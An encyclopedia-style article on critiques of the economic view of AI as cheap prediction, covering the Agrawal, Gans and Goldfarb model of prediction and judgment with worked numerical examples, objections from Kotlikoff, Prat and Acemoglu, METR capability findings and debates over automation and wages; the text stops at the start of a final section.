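# Critiques of the economic view of AI as cheap prediction

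## The claim that AI is cheap prediction

In the economics of technology, the view of artificial intelligence (AI) as cheap prediction holds that recent advances in AI amount to a fall in the cost of prediction, much as the first computers lowered the cost of arithmetic, and that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, developed the view and set it out for general readers in *Prediction Machines* (2018). Critics have since objected that current systems do more than predict, that machines can also exercise judgment, that the view neglects who gains and loses from automation, and that it leaves out the possibility of economic transformation or catastrophe.

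Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are academics who also advise new companies. Agrawal founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a program for young science-based firms, where Gans is chief economist and Goldfarb is chief data scientist. The three published a second book together, *Power and Prediction*, in 2022. Gans has kept to the original premise since then. The published summary of *The Microeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Gans wrote alone, describes recent advances in AI as "exclusively advances in statistical techniques for prediction".

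### Three ideas

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb first made the argument in November 2016, in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, an article for the website of Harvard Business Review. The article begins with the internet boom of the 1990s. Most economists thought that digital communication had lowered the cost of search and communication, and that the familiar rules about cheap inputs would explain its other effects, though many people thought it had overturned the old economics. The article proposes to treat AI as those economists treated the internet, by asking which activity it makes cheap.

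In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, an interview on the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb says that one of three ideas in the 2018 book *Prediction Machines* is that AI lowers the cost of prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information.

Another idea is that people find unexpected uses for whatever becomes cheap. When semiconductors made arithmetic cheap, accountants and data analysts benefited at once because their work already relied on it. Then engineers began to solve other problems with arithmetic. Photography, which had depended on film and chemistry, came to depend on computation. The authors saw a similar change in driving. Programmers had once written explicit rules for automated vehicles (if an object approaches, slow down), which worked in a warehouse but not on a city street, where the possible situations are endless. Developers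 then recast the task as predicting what a human driver would do given the sensor data, and trained systems on millions of miles of recorded human driving. Goldfarb now thinks this idea may have been the most important of the three.

Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable. Cheap arithmetic raised the value of digital camera components and lowered the value of film chemicals. In the economic view of AI, data and judgment are complements to machine prediction, and human prediction is its substitute.

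Their optimism about work rests on this last step. The 2016 article divides a visit to the doctor into data (scans and blood tests), prediction (the diagnosis and the likely result of each treatment), judgment (weighing the treatments given the patient's age, family and way of life), action and outcome. If diagnosis becomes cheap, doctors will diagnose more often and catch more conditions early. Patients will then face more decisions about treatment, each requiring judgment. The article concludes that human skill at predicting would lose value and human judgment would gain it. It adds that the line between the two "isn't clear cut", and that people would recast some judgment tasks as a series of predictions.

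### What the authors mean by prediction and judgment

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a short theoretical paper, defines prediction as using information one has to produce information one does not have. Forecasting tomorrow's weather from past weather fits this definition, and so does labeling a photograph, which does not involve the future. The paper uses "judgment" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean working out what each action is worth in each possible situation. A forecast of rain is little help to people who do not know how much they mind getting wet or carrying an umbrella.

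The main example for this claim is credit card fraud. A bank must approve or refuse each transaction. If it knew whether a transaction was fraudulent, the choice would be obvious, but under uncertainty it also needs to know the cost of each mistake. Suppose that approving a fraudulent transaction costs 100 dollars and that refusing an honest customer costs 5 dollars in lost goodwill. The bank should then refuse whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 5 percent. If the refused customer is likely to leave and the mistake costs 50 dollars, the bank should refuse only when the chance exceeds about 33 percent. It should therefore refuse a transaction with a 10 percent chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, although the prediction is the same. In this example, prediction means estimating the chance of fraud, and judgment means deciding how much each mistake costs.

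Fraud detection also shows how much prediction had improved by 2018. According to an extract from the book in the magazine Outlook Business, the leading methods caught about 80 percent of fraudulent transactions in the late 1990s and between 98 and 99.9 percent two decades later. Going from 98 to 99.9 percent cuts missed frauds by a factor of twenty, but the bank still has to decide how much a refused customer is worth to it.

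Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, found the fraud example convincing and added another in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019). In Prat's example, a university trains an algorithm on past admissions to predict applicants' grades. The algorithm may do this well, but the university also cares about its reputation and finances over decades. These depend on what sort of people its graduates become, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to that. Prat expected better predictions to lead university leaders to ask what they want from their students.

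### The model

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), a book chapter circulated as a working paper the year before, gives the formal version of the claim. In textbook decision theory, a person who doesn't know the state of the world picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and already knows the payoff of every action in every state. The chapter drops the assumption that the payoffs are known. Its decision-maker has to discover them by thinking, which takes time.

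The set-up has two possible states of the world and two actions. The safe action yields S in either state. The risky action yields either a high amount R or a low amount r, with R > S > r, and the decision-maker does not know in advance which amount it yields in each state. Prediction reveals the state, and judgment reveals what the risky action yields in one particular state.

Each attempt at judgment takes one period and succeeds with probability λ. After a failed attempt, the decision-maker waits and tries again, and a discount factor δ below 1 reduces payoffs that arrive later. Together, λ and δ determine the effective quality of judgment, λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ), written λ̂ in the paper and q here. A decision-maker who thinks about one state before acting gets, on average, q times the payoff that instant thought would have brought. If each attempt has an even chance of success and a period's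 delay reduces the payoff by one ninth, q is 0.9.

The following example illustrates the logic with numbers that are not the authors' own. Let R = 10, S = 7, r = 0 and q = 0.9. The more likely state has probability 0.6. In either state, the risky action has an even chance of being the right one.

Without prediction or judgment, the risky action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average, so the decision-maker takes the safe action and gets 7.

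Prediction alone does not help. Even if an AI system reveals the state without error, the decision-maker still does not know whether the risky action yields 10 or 0 in that state. Its expected value is still 5, so the safe action, which yields 7, remains the better choice.

With judgment alone, the decision-maker does best to take the safe 7 without thinking first. Thinking does provide information, but the delay reduces the payoff by more than the information raises it. Suppose the decision-maker thinks about the more likely state. Half the time, they find that the risky action yields 10 in that state. The other state remains a gamble worth 5, so the risky action is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 overall, which is more than 7. The other half of the time, the finding is unfavourable and they take the safe 7. The average is 7.5, which the delay reduces to 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75. Thinking about the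 second state as well, after a favourable finding about the first, gives a slightly lower value. This second round leads to 10 if the risky action is right in both states and to 7 otherwise, so it is worth 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65. The whole plan is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 7.65 + 0.5 × 7), or about 6.59.

Prediction and judgment add value together, although neither did alone. The AI system reveals the state first, so the decision-maker has to think about only that state. Half the time the risky action is right and yields 10; otherwise the safe action yields 7. The average is 8.5, and one round of delay reduces it to 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, which is 0.65 more than the safe action yields without delay.

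### Where the complementarity stops

The general result, Proposition 2, is that prediction and judgment are complements only while q is below a threshold, that is, while judgment is difficult enough. Above the threshold they are substitutes. With the numbers above, the threshold is about 0.94, and the value of adding perfect prediction changes with q as follows.

| Quality of judgment, q | Best result without prediction | Result with prediction | Gain from prediction |
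|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.94 | 7.05 | 7.99 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 7.75 | 8.50 | 0.75 |

The gain from prediction rises with q up to the threshold and then falls. Below the threshold, a decision-maker without prediction thinks about one state at most. Above it, thinking is quick enough that they will also consider the second state if the first finding is favourable. Further improvement in judgment then helps them in two rounds of thought, but helps someone who already knows the state in only one. Prediction therefore becomes less useful as people get quicker at working out what they want in each state.

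The abstract of the 2018 working paper describes prediction and judgment as complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult", which sounds like the reverse of the proposition. The table may reconcile the two statements. At q = 0.80, thinking is so slow that it is not worthwhile even when the state is known, so prediction adds nothing. Prediction and judgment are complements in a middle range, here from about 0.82 to 0.94, where judgment is hard but still worthwhile.

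A second qualification is that the effect of better prediction depends on the kind of judgment. In the companion paper, the authors distinguish between noticing hidden opportunities and noticing hidden costs. Without a prediction, people choose the safe action, and only noticing a hidden opportunity in the risky action can change their minds. When a prediction favours the risky action, only noticing a hidden cost can do so. Better prediction therefore makes it more valuable to spot hidden costs and less valuable to spot hidden opportunities, and the authors conclude that not all human judgment will be a complement to AI.

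The chapter then extends the model to many states and speculates about which tasks people would keep. In common situations, the best action is already known and can be programmed into a machine. In the rarest situations, no useful prediction is available, so the best option is a default action, which a machine can also take. People would keep the situations in between, where a machine can identify the situation but nobody has yet worked out the best response. Better prediction increases the number of these situations and so creates work for human judgment. It may also give firms a reason to study that judgment and program it into machines, which would reduce the number again.

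### The assumptions underneath

This argument rests on several premises, most of which the authors state openly. One is that recent AI consists of prediction technology. As evidence, they cite the content of machine learning textbooks and a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that almost all recent progress was of one type, in which a system turns an input into a simple response. They take no position on whether human intelligence is a form of prediction.

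They also assume that discovering payoffs requires a human understanding of the situation and that "it is not a prediction problem". Their reason is practical. Apart from rudimentary experiments in closed environments, they knew of no way for an AI system to infer people's preferences. They add in a footnote that, so far as the results bear on the comparative advantage of humans, "we assume that only humans can do judgment". The calculation of 7.65 does not depend on who or what does the thinking. The assumption enters when they read the result as a forecast about human work. *Prediction Machines* states more firmly that only humans provide judgment, "because only humans can express the relative rewards from taking different actions".

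In the technical papers, they limit the claim to the present. They write in the companion paper that judgment is uniquely human "at the moment", and they define it as the part of a decision that nobody can describe well enough to code. They add that each time a person overrules a machine, the intervention produces data the machine can learn from.

The model also has a single decision-maker, who does the thinking and receives the whole payoff. It includes no employer who might prefer a machine to a worker, and no rival or bystander affected by the decision.

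## Whether AI now does more than predict, and whether it can judge

The premise that recent AI is prediction technology drew criticism soon after *Prediction Machines* appeared. In *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?* (2019), Boston University economist Laurence Kotlikoff recommended the book but objected that it never clearly defines AI. He thought it risky to claim, without a definition, that the current generation of AI provides "tools for prediction and little else".

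### What counts as prediction

Kotlikoff offered his own definition of AI as tools that make, store and retrieve calculations and use them to guide people and machines. Older satellite navigation devices fit this definition, although they predicted nothing and only worked out the shortest route from a known set of roads. Newer devices also forecast congestion, which Kotlikoff regarded as an addition to the older calculation and sometimes a worthless one. If every driver follows the route with the best forecast, that route fills up until the alternatives are just as good, and drivers might as well choose at random. He also gave the example of automatic checkout, in which a scanner will record exactly what a customer carries out of the shop and charge the customer's account. Phone payments require street vendors in Chinese cities to open bank accounts, which exposes them to tax, and he expected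 such payments to matter far more to the world economy than driverless vehicles.

Much useful automation clearly involves no prediction. This is weaker evidence against the claim about recent AI, because Kotlikoff's definition covers nearly all software, whereas the authors were writing about machine learning, in which a system fits a statistical model to data. Kotlikoff conceded that new work in AI might be almost all about prediction.

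The authors' definition can also be criticized for the opposite reason, that it is too broad. If prediction means using information one has to produce information one lacks, then finding the shortest route on a map and doing long division both count. The authors exclude such cases by limiting prediction to the statistical sense, but the category is still very broad. In the Justified Posteriors interview, co-host Seth Benzell looked for a skill outside it. He imagined a system that has learned to associate umbrellas with rain and then sees the umbrellas of protesters in Hong Kong. Noticing that the context has changed seemed to Benzell a separate skill, perhaps a kind of taste. Goldfarb said that wrongly inferring rain would be a failure of prediction, and that judgment meant deciding whether it was worth paying to avoid such mistakes.

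Goldfarb's classification is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test. It counts any task as prediction once a machine learns it from data, so no ability learned this way could be evidence against the claim that AI is prediction.

### Systems that write, code and act

A language model writes text, including essays and computer programs, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, a November 2024 article for Harvard Business Review, defends its authors' description of AI as prediction on these grounds. It argues that tools which write and draw are still prediction engines, and that a firm's success with them depends on its data and judgment, as it does in fraud detection.

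Goldfarb has since conceded that he did not anticipate "how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems". The book discussed machine translation, but he was not really thinking about large language models. Self-driving vehicles took longer than the authors had expected, and radiologists are still at work. He also says that the advice to search an organization for its prediction problems no longer fits how people use AI. His concession does not refute the theory, since on this account language turned out to be another prediction problem. But the theory was of little help in identifying beforehand which activities would become prediction problems, which workers and firms need to know.

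Agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, raise a more practical difficulty. In the fraud example, the bank receives a probability for each transaction and applies its own costs to it. But if a firm asks an agent to repair its billing software, the agent chooses which files to read, whether to patch the fault or rewrite the component, and how much to test before stopping. Each step comes from prediction, but the firm never receives probabilities that it could combine with its own costs. Training has already shaped how the agent weighs the delay of more testing against the risk of an untested change. Thinking of the agent as a prediction machine gives a manager good reason to ask what data it learned from and to spell out which mistakes would be expensive, but it does not help the manager decide how many of these choices to leave to the agent.

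That decision matters more as tasks get longer. For METR, an organization that evaluates AI, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the "time horizon" of AI models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A person doing 27 hours of work would make many small decisions without asking anyone.

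### Judgment as something to predict

The authors' broad definition of prediction also makes it harder to separate prediction from judgment, because under that definition judgment is itself a prediction problem. What someone would decide after careful thought is information that nobody has yet, and their past decisions can help estimate it.

Goldfarb credits this idea to Prat's comment on the formal model, but Prat argued nearly the reverse, that judgment is a problem that "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". For example, a university would need theory or qualitative research to learn how students' grades relate to its long-term goals. Prat added that people respond to the systems that assess them. Applicants adjust to a new admissions policy and fraudsters to a new detection system, so data from before the change may not describe behavior after it. An organization then has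 to reason about behavior nobody has observed.

In a 2018 theoretical paper, Agrawal and colleagues themselves argued that prediction could replace some human judgment once people had overruled the machine often enough for it to learn from them. Designers could speed this up by having the machine offer predictions more often, so that people react to more of them. But they noted that some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to provide enough examples, that privacy keeps other data out of reach, and that workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training.

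Peter McCluskey, an investor, reviewed *Prediction Machines* on his Bayesian Investor Blog in September 2019. He expected the book's model to work rather well in the near term, but thought that many decades later, more data and computing power would make it possible to automate most judgment, perhaps by having an AI predict what a human would say after careful analysis. Such a system would do more than copy past decisions, many of which people make carelessly. But it would be harder to train, because records of careful analysis are scarcer than records of what people did.

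Lauri Lovén's *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that AI models already produce "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost per case, as when they rank job applications or write peer reviews. Lovén, who works on computing at the University of Oulu, thinks the scarce goods are now verified claims, legitimacy, reliable records of where a claim came from, and a community's tolerance for delegating its thinking. The article is an opinion piece without data, and "competent-looking" leaves open whether the rankings are any good. Ranking applicants against fixed criteria also doesn't require judgment in the economists' sense. But an employer who asks for the ten best applicants without saying how to weigh experience against qualifications leaves that judgment to the system.

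Richard Hill, in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), distinguishes evaluation, which means assessing something against a criterion, from organizational judgment, which means deciding which considerations matter and what to conclude from them. Judgment can remain expensive even after evaluation becomes cheap.

Hill cites two studies that test how well AI can evaluate. Addis and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT repeatedly rate people's creative work and compared its ratings with those of human experts. ChatGPT was about as consistent as the experts, but its scores differed systematically from theirs in level and spread. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, and a firm that funds every idea above a fixed score would make different choices depending on who did the rating. Kohli (2026) tested nine leading language models as judges and found that together they provided about as much information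 as two independent votes, so a panel of such models is a much weaker check than its size suggests.

### The value of a human judge beside a machine one

In the worked example from the formal model, a machine that can judge would reduce the value a human judge adds. Suppose a firm has machine prediction and a machine judge of quality 0.9, which together yield the same 7.65 as before. Hiring a person of quality 0.95 would raise the result to 0.95 × 8.5 = 8.075. The person would therefore add 0.425, compared with 1.075 when the firm had no machine judge and its alternative was the safe 7. Prediction still makes judgment more valuable, but the firm now has another source of judgment. If the machine judge's quality reached 0.95, the person would add nothing.

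The model treats judgment as slow but never wrong. The authors acknowledge this simplification in the 2018 paper, noting that human judgment has biases. If the machine instead judged instantly but got one case in ten wrong, it would recommend the risky action half the time, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the firm would take the safe 7 the other half. The overall average would be 8.0, and the person, still slow but accurate, would add only 0.075.

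Higher stakes reverse this. If wrongly taking the risky action loses 20 instead of yielding nothing, the machine's recommendation is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, no better than the safe action. The machine judge is then useless, and the person again adds 1.075. In this example, a fast but fallible machine displaces human judgment only when the loss from a mistake is small.

### The replies

Agrawal and Goldfarb have given different answers on whether machines can judge. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a conversation with Jim Euchner, Agrawal said that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb accepted that machines can in principle learn to predict judgment, given enough data, and said he expected people to "move up the stack" to higher-level choices.

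His example is a manager at a large healthcare organization who used to build AI tools. Now 20 or more people offer the manager a tool each week, and the manager chooses one or two. Choosing well requires knowing which decisions colleagues want to keep and who has the power to resist a change. Benzell suggested that an AI could do this job too. Goldfarb agreed that it might in principle, but thought that was a long way off. The manager did move to a higher-level job, but one organization needs few people to choose its tools, and Goldfarb's reply does not show that there will be as many jobs at the higher level as at the lower one.

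Another reply is that judgment is hard to predict because tastes change, people leave much of what they want unsaid, and no one can observe what would have happened had they chosen differently. Andrey Fradkin, the other host, pointed out that humans have this last problem too. Goldfarb agreed, and said he suspected that language models build some kind of model of the world from their training data.

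Goldfarb argues that even the most capable machines, if they serve humans, will still need humans in order to know what humans want. This may be right, but it supports a much weaker conclusion about work than the authors' original forecast. Diners know best whether they like a dish, but restaurants don't employ them to say so. People could likewise still determine what is valuable but lose the paid work of figuring out how to act on it.

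Goldfarb also finds human judgment in the companies that build AI. A firm that chooses a vendor lets it decide what matters, so he advises firms to settle their own measures of success before they meet vendors, who will otherwise persuade them to adopt the vendor's. On this account, people are still responsible for the machine's choices, but those people are the developer's staff. Goldfarb accepts that a few companies could gain "extraordinary power" as AI spreads their judgment. This reply preserves the importance of human judgment but weakens the forecast that many people will be needed to exercise it. When one developer decides how cautious an assistant should be, that decision affects every customer and leaves the customers' own managers with less to decide.

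### The authors' later model

In the 2018 paper, better prediction complements only the judgment that spots hidden costs. For a person who is equally good at spotting hidden costs and hidden opportunities, Agrawal and colleagues derived that prediction and judgment are complements only if the risky action's possible loss, measured against the safe action, is more than twice its possible gain (S − r > 2(R − S)). With a safe payoff (S) of 7 and a high payoff (R) of 10, the condition holds if the low payoff (r) is 0, since the possible loss is 7 and twice the possible gain is 6. It fails if the low payoff is 2, since the possible loss is then only 5.

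The same paper considers a person who oversees many decisions and whose judgment gets worse as they monitor more of them. This person will let the machine decide some cases where their own input would improve the result, so that they can concentrate on cases where judgment is worth more. Leaving a decision to a machine therefore doesn't prove that the machine judges better.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, rebuilt the argument around a worker who improves a product or a text in rounds. The worker needs "opportunity judgment", the ability to notice that something could be improved, and "payoff judgment", the older sense of judgment, which is knowing what to do with the result. The worker also needs skill in carrying out each improvement, and an AI tool substitutes for that skill.

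In this model, opportunity judgment always complements the tool, because noticing an improvement is worth more when the improvement is easier to make. Payoff judgment complements the tool only if the tool makes each attempt more likely to succeed, which it may not do because people who have the tool put in less effort. The 2025 paper therefore keeps the earlier conclusion that some human judgment does not complement AI.

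The 2018 and 2025 papers mean different things by "opportunity", so they seem to disagree about the value of spotting one. In the 2018 paper, an opportunity is a hidden benefit of an action already under consideration, and better prediction makes spotting it less valuable. In the 2025 paper, it is a chance to begin another round of improvement, and better tools make spotting it more valuable.

The newer result assumes that the tool does not notice opportunities itself. For full automation, the authors allow the machine some judgment but define it as at best equal to a person's. They argue that people must fix a machine's judgment in advance, in code or training data, so the machine cannot adapt to an unusual case as a person would.

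An example with invented numbers shows how much this ceiling matters. Suppose a person has an 80 percent chance of noticing the next improvement and stops after the first failure. Ignoring delay, they will find 0.8/0.2 = 4 improvements on average. A machine that is 90 percent as good has a 72 percent chance each round and finds about 2.6. Small differences compound because one missed opportunity ends the process. A machine with an 88 percent chance would find about 7.3, but the authors' definition rules out a machine that is better than the person.

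They also describe a paradox in which better tools make full automation less attractive by raising the value of flexible human judgment. This follows only if automated judgment does not improve along with the tools. That assumption fits poorly with AI agents that revise their plans partway through a task.

### Evidence from workplaces and tests

*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an article in the June 2025 issue of the International Monetary Fund's magazine, tries to explain why AI helps less skilled workers in some settings and highly skilled workers in others. Its evidence for the first pattern is a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of call center employees using an AI tool. With the tool, employees resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average, and novices and low-skilled workers resolved 34 percent more. Experienced and highly skilled workers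 gained very little.

The authors argue that good call center workers excel at predicting the best response to a customer, and that the tool supplies this prediction to other workers. But deciding how to answer an unhappy customer may also involve judgment about what the customer and the firm value, in which case the tool passed on the best workers' judgment too. The productivity figures are compatible with both views.

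For the second pattern, the article relies on a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI raised the output of the top tenth of scientists by 81 percent and did little for lower-skilled ones. Toner-Rodgers attributed the difference to the better scientists' judgment about which of the AI's suggestions to pursue. After an internal review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 16, 2025) that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and it asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The study therefore cannot count as evidence that AI makes human judgment more valuable.

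Agrawal and colleagues offer better support in a July 2025 paper, which cites an experiment in which Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. The authors interpret these three skills as matters of judgment, but acknowledge that the experiment did not measure judgment separately from skill in carrying out a task.

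In November 2026, METR tested the models' own judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what counts as good performance, which is close to judgment in the authors' sense. The results therefore fit their view that judgment is harder to automate than prediction.

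The reported explanation differs from the authors' own, which emphasized rare events and private data. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the present gap is weak evidence of a lasting one.

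## Acemoglu's objection: what matters is how automation is used

The formal model of AI as cheap prediction does not include an employer. In most workplaces an employer, not the workers, decides what the machine will do. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, starts from that decision. On this view, we can say little about how cheap prediction will affect workers until we know whether firms use AI to replace them or to help them.

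### Displacement and new tasks

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the task-based model, which treats jobs as bundles of tasks, each done by people or machines. In their 2019 account, which Gans summarizes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, automation has a displacement effect because machines take over tasks that people used to do. Innovation has a reinstatement effect when it creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Higher productivity may also raise demand for what an industry sells.

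An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each takes an equal share of spending, and people do 60 of them. Workers then earn 60 of a total income of 100. If machines take over ten of those tasks and output rises by 5 percent, workers earn half of 105, so their total pay falls to 52.5 even though the economy has grown. To restore pay to 60, output would have to rise by 20 percent, or people would have to find about 17 new tasks.

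Acemoglu thinks firms and governments can influence which effect dominates. His essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (July 2026), which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) published in translation, gives four reasons why the industry favors automation: large technology companies already make their money from software and advertising, concentrated markets hold back new entrants, developers are fixated on superhuman machines, and technology leaders underrate human skills. He proposes taxing labor and capital at the same rate, subsidizing demonstration projects, taxing digital advertising, and creating a market in which experts can sell high-quality data.

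The essay's example of a better use of AI is a tool that predicts which students will struggle, so that the teacher can help them. This is a prediction machine in the sense used in *Prediction Machines*. Acemoglu's argument is therefore mostly a contrast with the prediction view, and it criticizes the AI industry rather than the book. The authors made the dispute explicit by answering Acemoglu by name.

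Gans (2025), in *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, also criticizes the task-based model itself. In Gans's description, the model assumes that robots can do any task, that they do every task for which their opportunity cost is lower than labor's, and that people keep some work if they can find new tasks where they have the advantage. Gans objects that this leaves out what AI can actually do, and calls the mistake the "Lump of AI" fallacy.

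### The 2024 estimate

The same model produced a forecast much lower than most others. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The method is a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy.

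Acemoglu took the share of tasks exposed to AI, about 19.9 percent, from an earlier study of language models. Another study had estimated that firms could profitably automate about 23 percent of exposed computer vision tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. To estimate the saving on those tasks, Acemoglu averaged the 14 percent gain in the call center study and the 40 percent cut in time in a study of professional writing, which gave 27 percent of labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying this by the 4.6 percent of tasks gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years.

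A second figure, 0.53 percent, allows for tasks that will be harder for AI to learn because success depends on context and has no objective measure. The April 2024 draft had slightly higher figures, 0.71 and 0.55 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that 0.71 percent over a decade is only about 0.07 percent a year, and considered a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible instead.

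Readers can easily substitute their own numbers in Acemoglu's formula. If firms automated every exposed task at the same saving, the gain would be about 2.9 percent, and doubling the saving as well would raise it to 5.7 percent. The 23 percent figure is especially doubtful because it came from computer vision and Acemoglu applied it to AI in general. The formula also omits channels such as faster research, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues are the most important ones.

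Acemoglu's view has hardly changed since. According to Fortune (2026), in June 2026 he still expected that over the next decade productivity would rise by about 0.55 percent, about 5 percent of tasks would be profitably automated, and GDP would be 1 to 1.5 percent higher. The July essay maintains that adoption is slow because whole jobs require reliability and organizations have to change. Its example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers little benefit for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems.

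The argument about adoption is stronger than the one about capability. The experiments behind the 27 percent figure used models from 2023 or earlier, and METR's time horizons have grown more than twentyfold since March 2025. The essay's claim that AI's achievements in coding are confined to laboratory conditions is also out of date, because firms now use AI to write the software they sell. A forecast of small effects based on the old inputs could still turn out right, but only if organizations adopt AI much more slowly than the models improve.

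### Wages and demand

In a 2019 review, Kotlikoff made the broader complaint that *Prediction Machines* evaded the question of what future jobs would pay. The book says that there will still be jobs and that AI might increase inequality. Median real weekly earnings in the United States were only 7 percent higher than 40 years before. The book's examples of work for people included an adult to keep order on a self-driving school bus and guards for convoys of driverless trucks, but Kotlikoff replied that cameras and drones could do both jobs.

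Another question in the review is who will buy what firms make if they succeed in producing without workers. Kotlikoff drew on *Robots Are Us*, which presents a model he built with Seth Benzell, who later interviewed Goldfarb, and two others. In that model, AI improves technology but lowers wages. Workers then save less, investment falls, and eventually capital becomes so scarce that output and living standards can fall below what they would have been without AI.

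This outcome depends on who saves. If the owners of the machines invest the income that workers lose, the capital stock need not shrink, though inequality will still grow. Kotlikoff also acknowledged that the authors were writing for managers and were not macroeconomists. But the omission matters for their forecast about work, because a higher value for human judgment does little for people whose employers don't need them.

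### Whose tasks the machine takes

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) answer Acemoglu by changing one assumption in his model. A firm needs two tasks in equal amounts. Anyone can do the second, but only skilled workers do the first well. Acemoglu assumed that every worker was skilled. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb add a larger group of generic workers. Firms do not hire them at first, because dividing the job between two people wastes too much output. Once a machine does the first task, firms can employ everybody on the second.

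For example, take one skilled and three generic workers, each with two hours to work and able to earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere. (These numbers are not from the paper.) Before automation, the skilled worker makes 1 unit and earns at most 1. Suppose that separating the tasks loses 40 percent of output and that the machine costs 0.4 per unit. Each of the four workers now makes 1.2 units, worth 0.72 after the machine's cost. If the workers receive all of this, pay in the industry rises from 1 to 2.88. With only the skilled worker, automation would cut pay from 1 to 0.72, which is Acemoglu's result.

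Workers as a whole gain much less than the industry's figures suggest, because the generic workers were already earning 0.6 each elsewhere. Total pay rises only from 2.8 to 2.88, with the skilled worker losing 0.28 and each of the three generic workers gaining 0.12. With only two generic workers, total pay would fall slightly. The model also assumes that the industry can sell 4.8 units, up from 1, without lowering its price.

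The authors' real example is London's taxi drivers, who used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps gave that skill to anyone with a phone. Taxi drivers' wages fell, and millions of people with cars could do similar work through Uber and Lyft. Kotlikoff had used the same drivers as an example of people losing a middle-class life. Both descriptions are accurate, but the authors and Kotlikoff disagree about how to weigh a large loss for a few people against a small gain for many.

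In *Do we want less automation?* (Science, 2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue against steering research away from automation, on the grounds that automating some tasks can augment labor elsewhere. Goldfarb explained the argument in the Justified Posteriors interview using medicine. Doctors earn their pay through about ten years of higher education, much of which teaches them to diagnose patients and choose treatments, and both of these are prediction. If a machine did this part, someone with two to four years of training who was better at calming patients might do much of a doctor's work. Computers and the internet, by contrast, augmented people who were good at abstract thinking and already doing well, and inequality rose.

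Goldfarb presents this as a possibility that "hasn't really happened", and says the article gives reasons to doubt the call for less automation rather than rejecting it outright. Research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, which both Gans and Goldfarb cite, adds a qualification. When a machine takes over the expert part of an occupation, more people can enter it and wages are likely to fall, but when it takes over the routine part, fewer people remain and they earn more. The new medical workers might therefore earn more than they did before, but probably less than doctors do now.

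Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson had called for AI that makes human expertise more valuable. In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that no technology is pro-worker in itself, because its effect on jobs depends on how much more people buy when its products become cheaper. This weakens the case for sorting inventions into good and bad ones in advance, but not Acemoglu's proposal to tax labor and capital equally, which would change firms' incentives whatever the invention.

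### From single tasks to whole systems

Goldfarb acknowledges that when he and his coauthors wrote their 2019 paper on AI and labor, they knew only a task-based model in which machines substitute for people. They looked for new tasks that AI had created and found two, identifying space junk and treating complex diseases, both of which their editor had suggested. The paper concluded that AI's overall effect on labor was ambiguous. That summer the economist Timothy Bresnahan told Goldfarb that he hated the paper, because important technological change doesn't happen by replacing one task at a time.

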